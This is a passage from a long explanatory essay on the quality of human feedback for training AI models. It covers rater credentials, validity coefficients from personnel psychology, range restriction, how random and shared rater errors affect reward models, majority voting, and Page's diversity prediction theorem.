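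Combining everything in one label also sets a fixed trade-off between values. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose ratings came from an AI model. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the dataset's choices 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but a scorer trained on safety data agreed only 45.2% of the time, slightly below chance. How good the labels look therefore depends on which quality the developer wants.

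Overall scores tend to give too little weight to factual accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of online workers mark specific errors in models' answers and another group score the answers' overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers also checked answers carefully themselves and found that workers missed more factual errors when an answer sounded assertive. A confident answer that left out the risk of a seizure might therefore score well with raters who had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

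Vague instructions make it less clear whose views the feedback represents. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne points out that a rater could take this as a request for the company's view, the public's or their own. He suggests that this confusion may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

Some ratings may not express any judgement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing these raters makes sense if the aim is to copy the company's view or establish a fact. In a poll or a representative panel, it also changes whose views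 count, so rewriting the question may be a better first step.

### Splitting the judgement

Coyne recommends that developers collect ratings on each dimension separately, with different raters, instructions and checks where necessary. As evidence that separate ratings work better, he cites *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), but its direct comparison supports this only weakly. A model trained on UltraFeedback's overall scores averaged 60.3 on the paper's tests, and one trained on the average of UltraFeedback's scores for separate qualities reached 61.0. The gain is small, and because an AI model produced the ratings, we can learn little from it about human raters.

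*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence. Workers marked irrelevant passages, factual errors and missing information in long answers, and separately compared whole answers. A reward model for missing information predicted the workers' comparisons on that point 70.9% of the time, while one trained on overall preferences predicted those 57.2% of the time. The language model trained on the separate ratings made fewer factual errors than the one trained on overall preferences. Workers preferred its answers overall in 30.5% of cases and the other model's in 24.5%, and the rest were ties.

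Both kinds of rating took about six minutes per question, although workers examined one answer when marking errors and four when making comparisons. The workers didn't need to know the subject, because the researchers had given them passages to check the facts against. Splitting the rating of the vaccine answer would be more expensive, because a nurse, a parent and a member of a public panel would each have to read it. If each took six minutes, the nurse earned $60 an hour and the others earned $20, the ratings would cost $10. Asking the nurse for a single overall score would cost $6, but that score would be poor evidence about clarity and wouldn't carry the public's authority over tone.

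Raters who answer separate questions about a response may not judge each quality independently. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The workers rightly marked it as less relevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. Disliking an answer for one reason apparently made them see other faults in it. The researchers suggest that precise instructions, several examples and training for knowledgeable raters could reduce this effect. Having different people rate each quality should also help, though a nurse who finds an answer's lecturing offensive might still rate its medical content lower.

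### Who sets the weights

A developer that splits a judgement into parts but trains on a single score has to decide how much weight to give each part. Wu and colleagues chose weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual accuracy and 0.3 for completeness. They also tested relevance weights of 0.4 and 0.2. Going from the higher to the lower made answers about 46% longer on average. The proportion of sentences that their reward model classified as factually correct rose from 76% to 86%, but the proportion of shorter segments classified as relevant fell from 64% to less than 43%. These changes came from the choice of weight alone, because the raters' judgements were the same throughout.

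The public can help set the weights. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people to rate criteria for answers to contested prompts on a scale from −10 to 10. Participants could also add their own criteria. But the OpenAI researchers chose the formula for combining the ratings, which multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated at 6 on average therefore got a weight of 12, while one that a single participant wrote and rated at 10 got 10. With plain averages, the single participant's criterion would have counted for more. When the researchers used the formula to score new answers, individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time.

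Coyne replies that any single score already contains weights, so splitting the score only makes the problem of choosing them visible. He adds that developers can ask whether extension, evidence or authority should settle the weights too. That is fair, but somebody still has to choose among those three, and at present the company does.

### When a company wants only its own view

A company could accept all this and openly choose extension for everything. Better feedback would then mean closer agreement with the company, and a medical degree or a representative sample would matter only if it improved that agreement. Coyne gives two arguments for this choice: a company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks, and if it makes the decisions itself, it can't shift the blame for harm onto its raters. Ouyang and colleagues, whose own preferences helped to shape InstructGPT, said they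 were not claiming to be the right source of preferences. OpenAI has since published its rules for model behaviour, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls an internal "north star", so outsiders can now read the standard.

This is a good defence of a company's choices about style. It is weaker for questions of fact, because a company presumably wants its chatbot to give the real side effects of a vaccine, rather than the ones its staff believe in. Coyne allows that designers who want to follow an objective standard should choose raters who can follow it, even if those raters sometimes disagree with the designers.

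A company also doesn't always have a single view for raters to match. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers agreed with one another in about 73% of comparisons, and raters agreed with the researchers in about 77%. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, agreement among them rose to about 95%. A developer that wants to test raters against its own judgement therefore needs its staff to resolve their disagreements first.

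Choosing extension also limits what a company can say about its raters. Coyne warns against advertising the judgement of experts or the public while keeping the power to overrule it, because the company then appears to have handed over responsibility when it hasn't. OpenAI has been fairly clear in its public consultations that it keeps this power. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which organises public input on AI, asked a demographically representative sample of 1,000 Americans to rank statements about making AI safe. According to CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization*, OpenAI agreed to consider and respond to the results, not necessarily to follow them.

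For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to prompts about contested values. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of an AI model applying OpenAI's rules. The rankings gave OpenAI evidence about public opinion, but the company decided what to do with it. It considered changes based on the disagreements, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest.

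Even as a poll, the exercise had limits. OpenAI acknowledges that requiring participants to read English introduced selection bias. The data that Hitzig and colleagues later released from it include the views of about 17 people per prompt, so even a random sample would have had a margin of error of about 24 percentage points on each prompt. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) finds that RLHF in general falls short of survey research standards, including in how developers define the population they are asking about. A developer that hasn't said whose opinion it wants can't show that its raters, however qualified, represent those people.

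## How well degrees, schools and job titles predict good judgement

When a developer wants raters who can tell right answers from wrong ones, a credential is useful only if its holders make fewer mistakes than the other people the developer could hire. Some psychologists have looked for the occupations in which experienced people judge well, and others have measured how well the facts in a job application predict a person's later work. None of them studied AI raters, so their findings suggest what a developer should expect but don't show how well credentials predict the judgement of AI raters.

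### When experienced people judge well

Psychologists who studied decisions often found experts' judgement flawed, while those who studied how experts think often found it impressive. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that the two groups had looked at different kinds of work. Decision researchers had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and the others had mostly studied experts in fields with stable subject matter, such as physics.

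Shanteau reviewed existing studies and sorted occupations by how well their members performed. Livestock judges, grain inspectors, chess masters, astronomers, test pilots, mathematicians and accountants did well. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some tasks and poor at others. The review doesn't measure how much better one occupation is than another. But long education clearly doesn't separate the lists, since psychiatrists and court judges spend many years qualifying and livestock judges need no doctorate.

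Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often intuition fails, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition worked. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

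Nurses in neonatal intensive care work under both conditions. Some could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood test turned positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers questioned them about particular cases, the nurses described the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A stock trader can practise for just as long without gaining a similar skill, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that predicted it.

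Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them. He had plenty of experience, and every new case seemed to confirm his skill.

Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasters, published in 2005, is the best-known case where credentials did not help. Over about fifteen years, he compared long-term forecasts of political and economic events by highly educated, experienced experts with forecasts by untrained newspaper readers. The experts were no more accurate. Kahneman and Klein think this is because history is too complex for anyone to forecast that far ahead. The result is therefore weak evidence about questions with a settled answer. A political scientist who predicts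 the next decade's wars no better than a newspaper reader may still be much better at noticing that a chatbot has misdescribed how a parliament passes a law.

Experts who have relevant knowledge may still apply it inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians used personality-test profiles to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. The researcher, Lewis Goldberg, built a simple formula to imitate each clinician's judgements, then tested both on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They contained nothing the clinicians didn't know, but they treated the same information the same way every time.

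Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that people develop expertise in decisions only under conditions researchers can specify. A job title doesn't show whether those conditions held for the task a rater will do. Professionals are usually expert at some parts of their work and not others, a pattern Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for example, may be good with hard data such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

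### Whether standing predicts accuracy

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether the experts with the highest standing give the most accurate answers. Its six workshops in Australia and New Zealand included 123 people from fields such as medicine, epidemiology, biosecurity and ecology. They ranged from relative novices to people with decades of experience and more than 200 publications.

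Participants briefly described their careers to one another. Each then privately scored everyone in the group, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well that person would answer questions about the meeting's subject. The researchers defined a person's status as the average score the others gave them. Everyone then answered five to ten factual questions for which the researchers had the true values. They saw the group's answers, usually discussed them, and answered again.

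People's scores for their own status agreed closely with their colleagues' scores for them, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.94, even though some groups had little more than one-minute introductions to go on. Status was a much poorer guide to accuracy. The correlations between status and accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 in the first round of answers and from −0.12 to 0.47 in the second, where a positive number means that higher-status people came closer to the truth. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

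Weighted by group size, the six correlations between status and accuracy average about 0.18 in favour of higher status in both rounds, which suggests a weak relationship rather than none. The groups were so small that a correlation had to reach about 0.4 in the largest, and 0.55 in the smallest, to count as significant. The study also compared accuracy with colleagues' opinions of a person, not with the person's degree. Qualifications correlated with status at 0.56 in one workshop but only 0.02 in another, where everyone had a relevant postgraduate qualification.

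Each group contained at least one person who was consistently fairly accurate, but status did not predict which person. "The only way to identify them is to test participants," Burgman and colleagues wrote. They also found that a group's average answer after discussion was usually at least as accurate as the initial answer of its most highly regarded member. A developer that can afford either one eminent specialist or several ordinary ones might do better with several, as long as they don't all make the same mistake.

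### Validity coefficients

Employers have been asking what predicts good work for much longer than AI developers have. Personnel psychologists measure how well a selection criterion predicts later performance using the correlation between the two, called the validity coefficient. A coefficient of 0 means the criterion is no better than choosing applicants at random, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly.

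*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on 19 criteria for selecting employees. Most of the studies measured job performance by supervisors' ratings. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) later revised many of the estimates of how well these criteria predict performance, mostly downwards.

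| Criterion | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Years of education | 0.10 | Not re-estimated |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Work-sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |

In a work-sample test, applicants do part of the job, such as repairing a faulty motor. In a structured interview, interviewers ask every applicant the same job-related questions and score the answers by a fixed method. Unstructured interviews have a lower coefficient, 0.19 in the 2022 estimates.

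The estimates fell for different reasons. For work samples, Sackett and colleagues replaced an older review with an analysis of 54 studies and about 10,500 people. For experience, they switched from time in the current job to experience before being hired, which is what a recruiter sees on a CV. For interviews, they rejected a statistical correction that had raised the older figure. For job knowledge, they replaced a report on petroleum industry jobs with a broader analysis, and left out a correction that would have raised its result from 0.40 to 0.62. They left education out because the original report contained too little information to check its estimate of 0.10. That estimate is the most relevant one for selecting people by credentials, but it is also one of the least certain.

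Schmidt and Hunter also examined a method, common in government hiring, that awards applicants points for each year of schooling, each course and each year of experience. They call it "credentialistic", and its coefficient was 0.11. Platforms that rank raters by adding up items on a CV use a similar method.

Experience seems to predict performance better in the first few years of a job. Among people with up to five years in a job, it correlated with supervisors' ratings at 0.33 and with work-sample scores at 0.47. After about five years, more experience added little. That research covered jobs of medium complexity, so the limit may come later for surgeons, but a rule that favours twenty years over ten would need separate evidence.

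Knowledge predicts job performance better when it is relevant to the job. In the analysis of job-knowledge tests that Sackett and colleagues used, tests designed for the specific job had an uncorrected correlation of 0.31 with performance. The correlation was 0.22 across all the tests, including irrelevant ones such as a mechanical test for stenographers. This supports asking raters for a degree in the subject rather than any degree, although a degree is less direct evidence than a test of what a person knows now.

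### What a coefficient is worth

Suppose a company has many applicants and takes the top fifth on some criterion. If scores follow a bell curve, the people it takes are on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean on that criterion. Their average advantage in skill is smaller, because the criterion predicts skill imperfectly:

average gain in skill = 1.4 × validity coefficient

Someone one standard deviation above the mean outperforms about 84% of people. At a coefficient of 0.1, selecting the top fifth of applicants raises average skill by 0.14 standard deviations, and someone at that level would outperform about 56% of all applicants rather than 50%. At 0.3, the gain is 0.42, enough to outperform about 66%. Using the 2022 figures, the gain is 0.46 for a work sample, 0.56 for a job-knowledge test and 0.59 for a structured interview.

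The gains are averages. About 44% of the people selected would still be worse than the average applicant if the coefficient were 0.1, and about 28% if it were 0.4.

Being more selective helps little when the criterion is weak. The top 1% of applicants average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, so a company that rejected 99 out of 100 on a criterion with a coefficient of 0.1 would gain 0.27 standard deviations. It would gain more by giving a work sample and keeping one applicant in five. A company also can't keep raising a degree requirement, because degree level can't be used to rank applicants who all have doctorates.

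Schmidt and Hunter estimate that in managerial and professional jobs, one standard deviation of performance is worth 48% of an average worker's output. A gain of 0.14 standard deviations is then worth about 7% more output, and a gain of 0.56 about 27%. For a rough comparison, GlobalLogic paid its super raters about 25% to 30% more than its generalists, apparently for their degrees. If rating resembled the jobs in the research, that premium would be hard to justify with a coefficient of 0.1. It could still be worth paying if the degree-holders caught rare but seriously harmful mistakes, which would barely show up in a measure of average output.

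### University prestige

Some recruiters favour prestigious universities, as Mercor did in its listing for generalists. Researchers who studied whether university rank predicts performance described their results in the NZ Herald. They followed 28,339 students from 294 universities in 79 countries, who worked for two months in international online teams on consulting projects for real companies. The universities ranged from the world's top 10 to about 20,000th place.

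Students from higher-ranked universities did better, but overall performance rose by only 1.9% for every 1,000 places in the ranking. Students from a top university outperformed those from an average one, about 10,000 places lower, by 19%. Most employers choose from a much narrower range of universities. At the same rate, a gap of 200 places implies a difference of about 0.4%.

The researchers found that students from higher-ranked universities had higher scores on cognitive tests, better English and better technical writing. These would all help a rater, but a recruiter can test for each directly. The students were no more motivated or hard-working than the others, so a university's ranking seems to be a weak predictor of whether a rater will still read carefully by the two-hundredth answer of the week. Some were also less friendly and more prone to conflict, which matters more for raters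 who have to settle disagreements in meetings than for those who work alone.

University prestige predicted performance much better on a puzzle that Kahneman and Klein discuss. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About 50% of students at universities such as MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong, compared with as many as 90% at somewhat less selective ones. Checking an answer that feels right is close to what a rater has to do, so a gap this large is a reason to recruit from selective universities. But a company that relied on the university's name would still hire many people who don't check, and it could identify them with a few questions.

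A prestigious job title may partly repeat the information in a prestigious degree. *It takes more than merit*, a 2015 report on research led by the University of Colorado Boulder, describes how small differences in a university's prestige greatly affect whether its doctoral graduates become professors. According to the report, the effect is too large for differences in educational quality alone to explain. A recruiter who gives one point for a famous doctorate and another for a university post may therefore be counting the same advantage twice.

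### Why credentials look weak where everyone has them

All these coefficients depend on who is in the sample. Correlations shrink when the people in it are alike, an effect that statisticians call range restriction. Suppose that, among everyone who applies to rate medical answers, scores on a medical test correlate at 0.5 with accuracy. A company hires only the top half on the test. The spread of test scores among the people it hires is then 0.6 of the spread among applicants. Writing *r* for the original correlation and *u* for the remaining share of the spread, the correlation among the hired raters is

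r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With *r* at 0.5 and *u* at 0.6, this comes to 0.33. If the company hires only the top tenth, *u* is 0.41 and the correlation drops to 0.23. The test is as good as before, but the company hasn't hired the low scorers whose work would have shown the test's value. If every rater has a doctorate, having one can't correlate with accuracy.

Schmidt and Hunter stress that the coefficient of 0.10 for education applies to people seeking the same job, who have usually had similar schooling. Applicants for a typical semi-skilled job might have between 9 and 12 years of it. In the general population, education correlates with mental ability at about 0.55. The 0.10 figure is therefore reasonable for choosing between two candidates who both look suitable, but not for comparing a physician with a randomly chosen adult.

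Researchers can try to undo range restriction by estimating what the correlation would have been among all applicants, but they need to know how far selection narrowed the sample. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers corrected far too much. In most validity studies, researchers give a new test to employees hired by some other method. If that method correlates at 0.5 with the new test, using it to hire the top half of applicants leaves 92% of the spread in test scores, so the correlation needs little correction. One analysis had nevertheless raised the coefficient for structured interviews from 0.37 to 0.51.

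Some personnel psychologists think the revision lowered the estimates too much. The practical difference is small if Sackett and colleagues are right about how much range restriction is plausible. When they assumed the highest average restriction they considered plausible, their estimates rose by about 0.02, and none rose by more than 0.04.

A company that admits only raters with degrees restricts its sample directly, which is the severe kind of restriction. If it then finds that raters with doctorates are no more accurate than those with master's degrees, it has a good reason not to pay extra for doctorates, but it has learned almost nothing about how accurate the people it turned away would have been.

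### The degree as a threshold

The best argument for credentials is that they can exclude people who can't do the task at all. In medicine, law and mathematics, that includes many laypeople. Someone who has never studied algebraic topology can't find the false step in a proof in that field, however careful they are, and will have to judge the proof by its style. A degree may be an excellent way to exclude such people even if it does little to predict which of two mathematicians will find the step first. Despite their doubts about standing, Burgman and colleagues accept that experts usually estimate facts in their own field better than laypeople do.

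An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Of 1,000 people who apply to a company to check proofs, 100 have a mathematics degree. Eighty of those 100 can do the work, as can 45 of the other 900. Requiring the degree instead of hiring at random would raise the expected share of competent hires from one in eight to four in five. The correlation between having the degree and being competent is 0.68 in this pool, higher than any coefficient in the table. It can't be calculated among the 100 graduates because they all have the degree, so the company needs some other way to find the 20 who can't do the work.

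The requirement also excludes 45 of the 125 competent applicants, or 36%. Whether that matters depends on how many raters the company needs and how expensive it is to test the 900 excluded applicants, only 5% of whom would pass. Checking degrees before testing may be the cheapest way to fill a small team. A company short of mathematicians would have more reason to let anyone take the test.

The argument weakens as the task gets easier for outsiders. If 80% of graduates and 75% of other people can tell whether a recipe is clear, a degree requirement achieves almost nothing and still excludes most of the competent applicants. The argument also holds only within the credential's field. A cardiologist's licence is good evidence that she can follow a discussion of heart drugs, weaker evidence that she can follow one about a rare skin disease, and no evidence that she can judge a contract. When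 GlobalLogic gave super raters questions outside their fields, it lost the benefit of their credentials.

The argument for credentials doesn't apply to contested questions, because people without a degree can do the task too. A layperson can say whether an answer about abortion or immigration treats their own view fairly.

### Whether rating teaches good judgement

Rating a model's answers meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions only in part. Many factual questions are regular enough. For example, drugs interact the same way from week to week, and an invalid proof stays invalid. But no rater can learn to judge a chatbot's predictions about the distant future, such as who will win an election ten years away.

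The bigger problem is getting feedback on one's own ratings. A programmer who runs the code in two answers finds out within seconds which one works. A rater who prefers one answer about a medicine usually doesn't learn whether it would have harmed a patient who followed it. Kahneman and Klein would not expect raters to gain skill from thousands of ratings without correction. Any skill on medical questions has to come from elsewhere, which favours practising professionals such as hospital pharmacists, who often hear what happened after they catch a dangerous prescription.

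The feedback that raters do get is often about how well they agree with colleagues or with the developer's staff. It can teach them to apply written guidelines, which is the right skill if the developer wants its own view copied. But it can mislead them about facts, as the typhoid physician's ward rounds misled him. If most raters in a pool favour confident answers, a newcomer who learns to do the same will see their agreement score rise and have good reason to think they are getting better at spotting the truth.

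A professional's skill may also fail to carry over to rating. Physicians can question and examine their patients, while a rater sees only a few lines from a stranger and two fluent replies. A physician who is excellent at diagnosis can still be slow to notice that a reply has left out a warning. Writing example answers is closer to the ordinary work of some professions, such as law, where junior lawyers write memos and have them corrected. A good record at such work is better evidence that someone can write good examples than that they can choose well between two replies they didn't write.

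Raters don't reliably know when a question is beyond their expertise. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor sign of accuracy, even among experts. They make a partial exception for fields with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes, where people such as engineers and weather forecasters tend to refuse questions outside their competence. Developers benefit from that restraint only if they allow raters to refuse, as Google did until December 2024.

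## How rater errors pass into the reward model

Every rater sometimes picks the worse answer, and the effect on the trained model depends on whether other raters make the same mistake. Random errors slow the reward model's learning, but the developer can make up for this by buying more labels. If many raters share an error, the reward model learns it, and buying more labels from the same people only reinforces the error. The calculations below assume that one answer is better, but on contested questions an apparent error may be a minority opinion.

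### What a more accurate rater is worth

If each correct choice counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1, a rater who is right with probability *p* averages *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. This average is the signal in a label. It is 1 for a perfect rater, 0.6 for one who is right 80% of the time, 0.4 for one who is right 70% of the time, and 0 for one who chooses by coin flip.

Chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so a signal half as strong takes four times as many labels to detect. If a rater is right with probability *p*, the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(2*p* − 1)². One label from a rater who is right 80% of the time is therefore as useful as (0.6/0.4)², or 2.25, labels from a rater who is right 70% of the time.

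| Rater's accuracy | Signal per label | Labels needed to match one from a perfect rater |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 25 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 1.2 |

A ten-point gain in rater accuracy helps most when raters barely beat chance. Going from 60% to 70% makes each label four times as valuable, while going from 80% to 90% makes it less than twice as valuable.

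The squared term comes from learning theory. Heinecke and Reyzin (2019), in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise*, use it in a bound on how many randomly mislabeled examples are enough to train a classifier. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, found a matching result for a method that trains a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. If a share ε of *n* labels is flipped and the model has *d* parameters, its shortfall from the best possible model is at most proportional to

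1/(1 − 2ε) × √(*d*/*n*)

Because 1 − 2ε equals 2*p* − 1, the number of labels must again be proportional to 1/(2*p* − 1)² to keep this limit constant.

These are worst-case limits, so 2.25 is only a rough guide. *Who Said What* (2017) instead values a label by how much information it carries about the truth. For a choice between two answers, that method makes one label from a rater who is right 80% of the time worth about 2.3 labels from a rater who is right 70% of the time, which is close to 2.25. The paper tested its method on images of handwritten digits where only 20% of the labels were correct. It predicted that 60,000 of these labels would be worth 1,148 correct ones, and in practice about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results.

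Random errors also make a trained model less decisive. A formula in *ROPO* (2024) shows by how much:

learned preference − ½ = (2*p* − 1) × (true preference − ½)

If answer B should win 90% of the time and raters flip 30% of the labels at random, the model learns that B wins 66% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two scores falls from 2.2 to about 0.7. B still scores higher, so enough labels will put the answers in the right order despite random errors, as long as raters are right more often than not. Chowdhury and colleagues also devised a correction that removes this shrinkage in the gap on average, but a developer has to estimate the error rate to use it and still needs extra labels.

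More labels don't help if raters are wrong more often than right. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that people's choices contradicted the benchmark's own reward 60% of the time in one set of robot-control data and 55% in another. A model that learned those choices perfectly would also contradict the benchmark more often than it agreed. But the people may have been looking for something that the benchmark's reward doesn't measure, rather than judging badly.

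### Accuracy compared with pay

A rater who costs *k* times as much must supply √*k* times the signal to be worth the money. Pay ratios vary widely. Mercor says the average contracted rate for its experts is $90 an hour. Futurism's *Short Changed* describes a Mercor project for Meta that employed about 5,000 data labelers at its peak and paid $21 an hour. When it ended, Mercor offered workers a very similar project at $16 an hour. The table compares these rates with GlobalLogic's and with the $400 an hour that PYMNTS reported for civil rights attorneys.

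| Pay comparison | Ratio | Accuracy needed if cheaper raters are 70% accurate | If they are 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalLogic super rater ($21) and generalist ($16) | 1.3 | 73% | 61% |
| Mercor's average ($90) and its first Meta project ($21) | 4.3 | 91% | 71% |
| Mercor's average ($90) and its second project ($16) | 5.6 | 97% | 74% |
| Top attorney rate ($400) and the median for AI training ($50) | 8 | Impossible | 78% |

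GlobalLogic's premium would pay for itself if raters with degrees were three percentage points more accurate. The attorney's premium would not pay for itself on any question that ordinary raters get right 70% of the time, because even a perfect label is worth only 6.25 of theirs. On a point of civil rights law that laypeople get right 55% of the time, a label from an attorney who is right 80% of the time is worth 36 of theirs. Whether an expensive rater is worth the money therefore depends at least as much on the cheaper raters' accuracy as on the expert's.

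The table assumes that everyone works at the same speed and that all errors are random and equally harmful. It uses what workers earn, not what the developer pays the platform, and leaves out the cost of unusable work, which can be large. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people and language models at working out whether "they" was singular or plural. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowdworkers, which raised the price of 100 usable labels from $40.98 to $93.33. Labels from carefully recruited local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were 80.8% accurate.

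By the same study's calculation, crowdworkers cost less than students per 100 correct labels, at $59.82 against $85.13. This comparison is misleading for training, because random guessing gets half of two-way choices right. The crowdworkers' figure seems to use the lower price of $40.98 per 100 labels, which implies that they were about 68.5% accurate. If each label was a choice between singular and plural, a student's label was worth about 2.8 crowdworker labels at that accuracy but cost 1.7 times as much.

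### Majority voting

A developer can ask several ordinary raters the same question and take the majority answer instead of hiring better raters. Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such raters, this rises to 83.7%, which was rounded to 84% in the earlier discussion of Condorcet's theorem.

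A majority vote of three 70% raters is almost as accurate as one 80% rater, but voting wastes some of the information in their labels. By the squared-signal measure, a majority label from three such raters is worth about two single labels, and one from five is worth about 2.8. The developer would usually learn more by giving the raters different questions. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) proves that, for its training method and a large enough budget, labeling each item once is best when workers are at least 82.5% accurate. In its experiments, labeling once was also best at much lower accuracy.

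Voting makes more sense when a few answers must be nearly certain, for example when a developer is building a test for raters. Heinecke and Reyzin give a formula by which 67 raters who are 70% accurate, or 30 who are 80% accurate, are enough to guarantee a majority error below 1%. Fewer would be enough in practice, but the ratio between the two numbers is again about 2.25.

### Errors that raters share

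Voting helps much less when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose the five 70% raters all give the same answer on half the questions, perhaps because they trust the same website, and answer independently on the rest. Their majority is right 70% of the time on the first half and 83.7% on the second, which averages 76.8%. A single 80% rater would do better. Adding more raters like these could not raise the majority's accuracy above 85%, whereas adding fully independent ones would bring it close to 100%.

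Shared mistakes do more damage when they follow a pattern. Suppose two pools of raters are each right on 70% of comparisons. In the first pool, mistakes fall at random. In the second, raters are right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the comparisons. In the remaining quarter, a confident answer overlooks a dangerous drug interaction, and they choose the safer answer only 10% of the time.

A reward model trained on the first pool's labels learns to prefer the safer answer. One trained on the second pool's labels learns to prefer the less safe answer on drug interactions, because those labels consistently favor it. Taking the majority vote of five raters from the second pool makes this worse. Overall accuracy rises from 70% to 74.6%, but accuracy on drug interactions falls from 10% to less than 1%. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would think the labels had improved.

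Real raters may well behave somewhat like the second pool, since Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. Adding a few experts would not be enough. If pharmacists were right 80% of the time on the drug questions, they would have to supply more than 57% of those labels for the safer answer to win most comparisons. Sending every drug question to the pharmacists would work better than scattering the pharmacists through the pool.

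This is a stronger argument for relevant credentials than the table of pay ratios. Pharmacists are trained to avoid the mistake that the other raters share, and adding more raters without that training would not correct it. But people who trained together can share errors of their own, such as an outdated guideline they all learned as students. A pool of only pharmacists from one school would correct one set of shared errors but might introduce another.

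### Page's identity

The social scientist Scott Page popularised a formula for how the errors of a group's members combine. In *The Difference* (2007) he calls it the diversity prediction theorem. It applies to numerical guesses:

squared error of the average guess = average squared error of the individual guesses − spread of the guesses

The spread is the variance of the guesses, which is the average squared distance between each guess and the group's average. Suppose the true value is 50 and two groups of three people guess it.

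| Guesses | Group average | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58, 60, 62 | 60 | 102.7 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 35, 55, 66 | 52 | 168.7 | 164.7 | 4 |

People in the first group generally guess more accurately, but they all guess too high, so averaging their guesses hardly reduces the error. The second group's errors are larger but mostly cancel out when averaged. An employer who hired for individual accuracy would choose the first group and get the worse estimate.

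The identity always holds because it is algebra, but it doesn't imply that a developer should seek out disagreement. Spread and individual error usually rise together. If someone who guesses 90 joins the second group, the spread more than doubles, but the group's average moves from 52 to 61.5 and becomes less accurate than the first group's. Variety helps only when it raises the spread by more than it raises individual error, and a developer can't check this without knowing the true value.

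When raters choose between two responses, the share who choose correctly determines how much they disagree. Unlike a pool making numerical guesses, a pool judging a single comparison therefore can't have more variety at the same accuracy. For preference data, the important thing is whether raters get the same comparisons wrong.

Page is also known for a bolder claim, that "diversity trumps ability". He and the economist Lu Hong published a theorem in 2004 about groups of problem-solvers who take turns trying to improve a solution. Under its conditions, a randomly chosen group beats a group of the best individual performers. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2014 that the theorem's assumptions guarantee its result and that it has little mathematical content. The theorem assumes that whenever a solution could be better, somebody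 in the population can improve it, so a large enough random group never gets permanently stuck. It also draws everyone from a limited set of types, so in a very large population the top performers are all copies of the single best type and the "high-ability" group has only one method.

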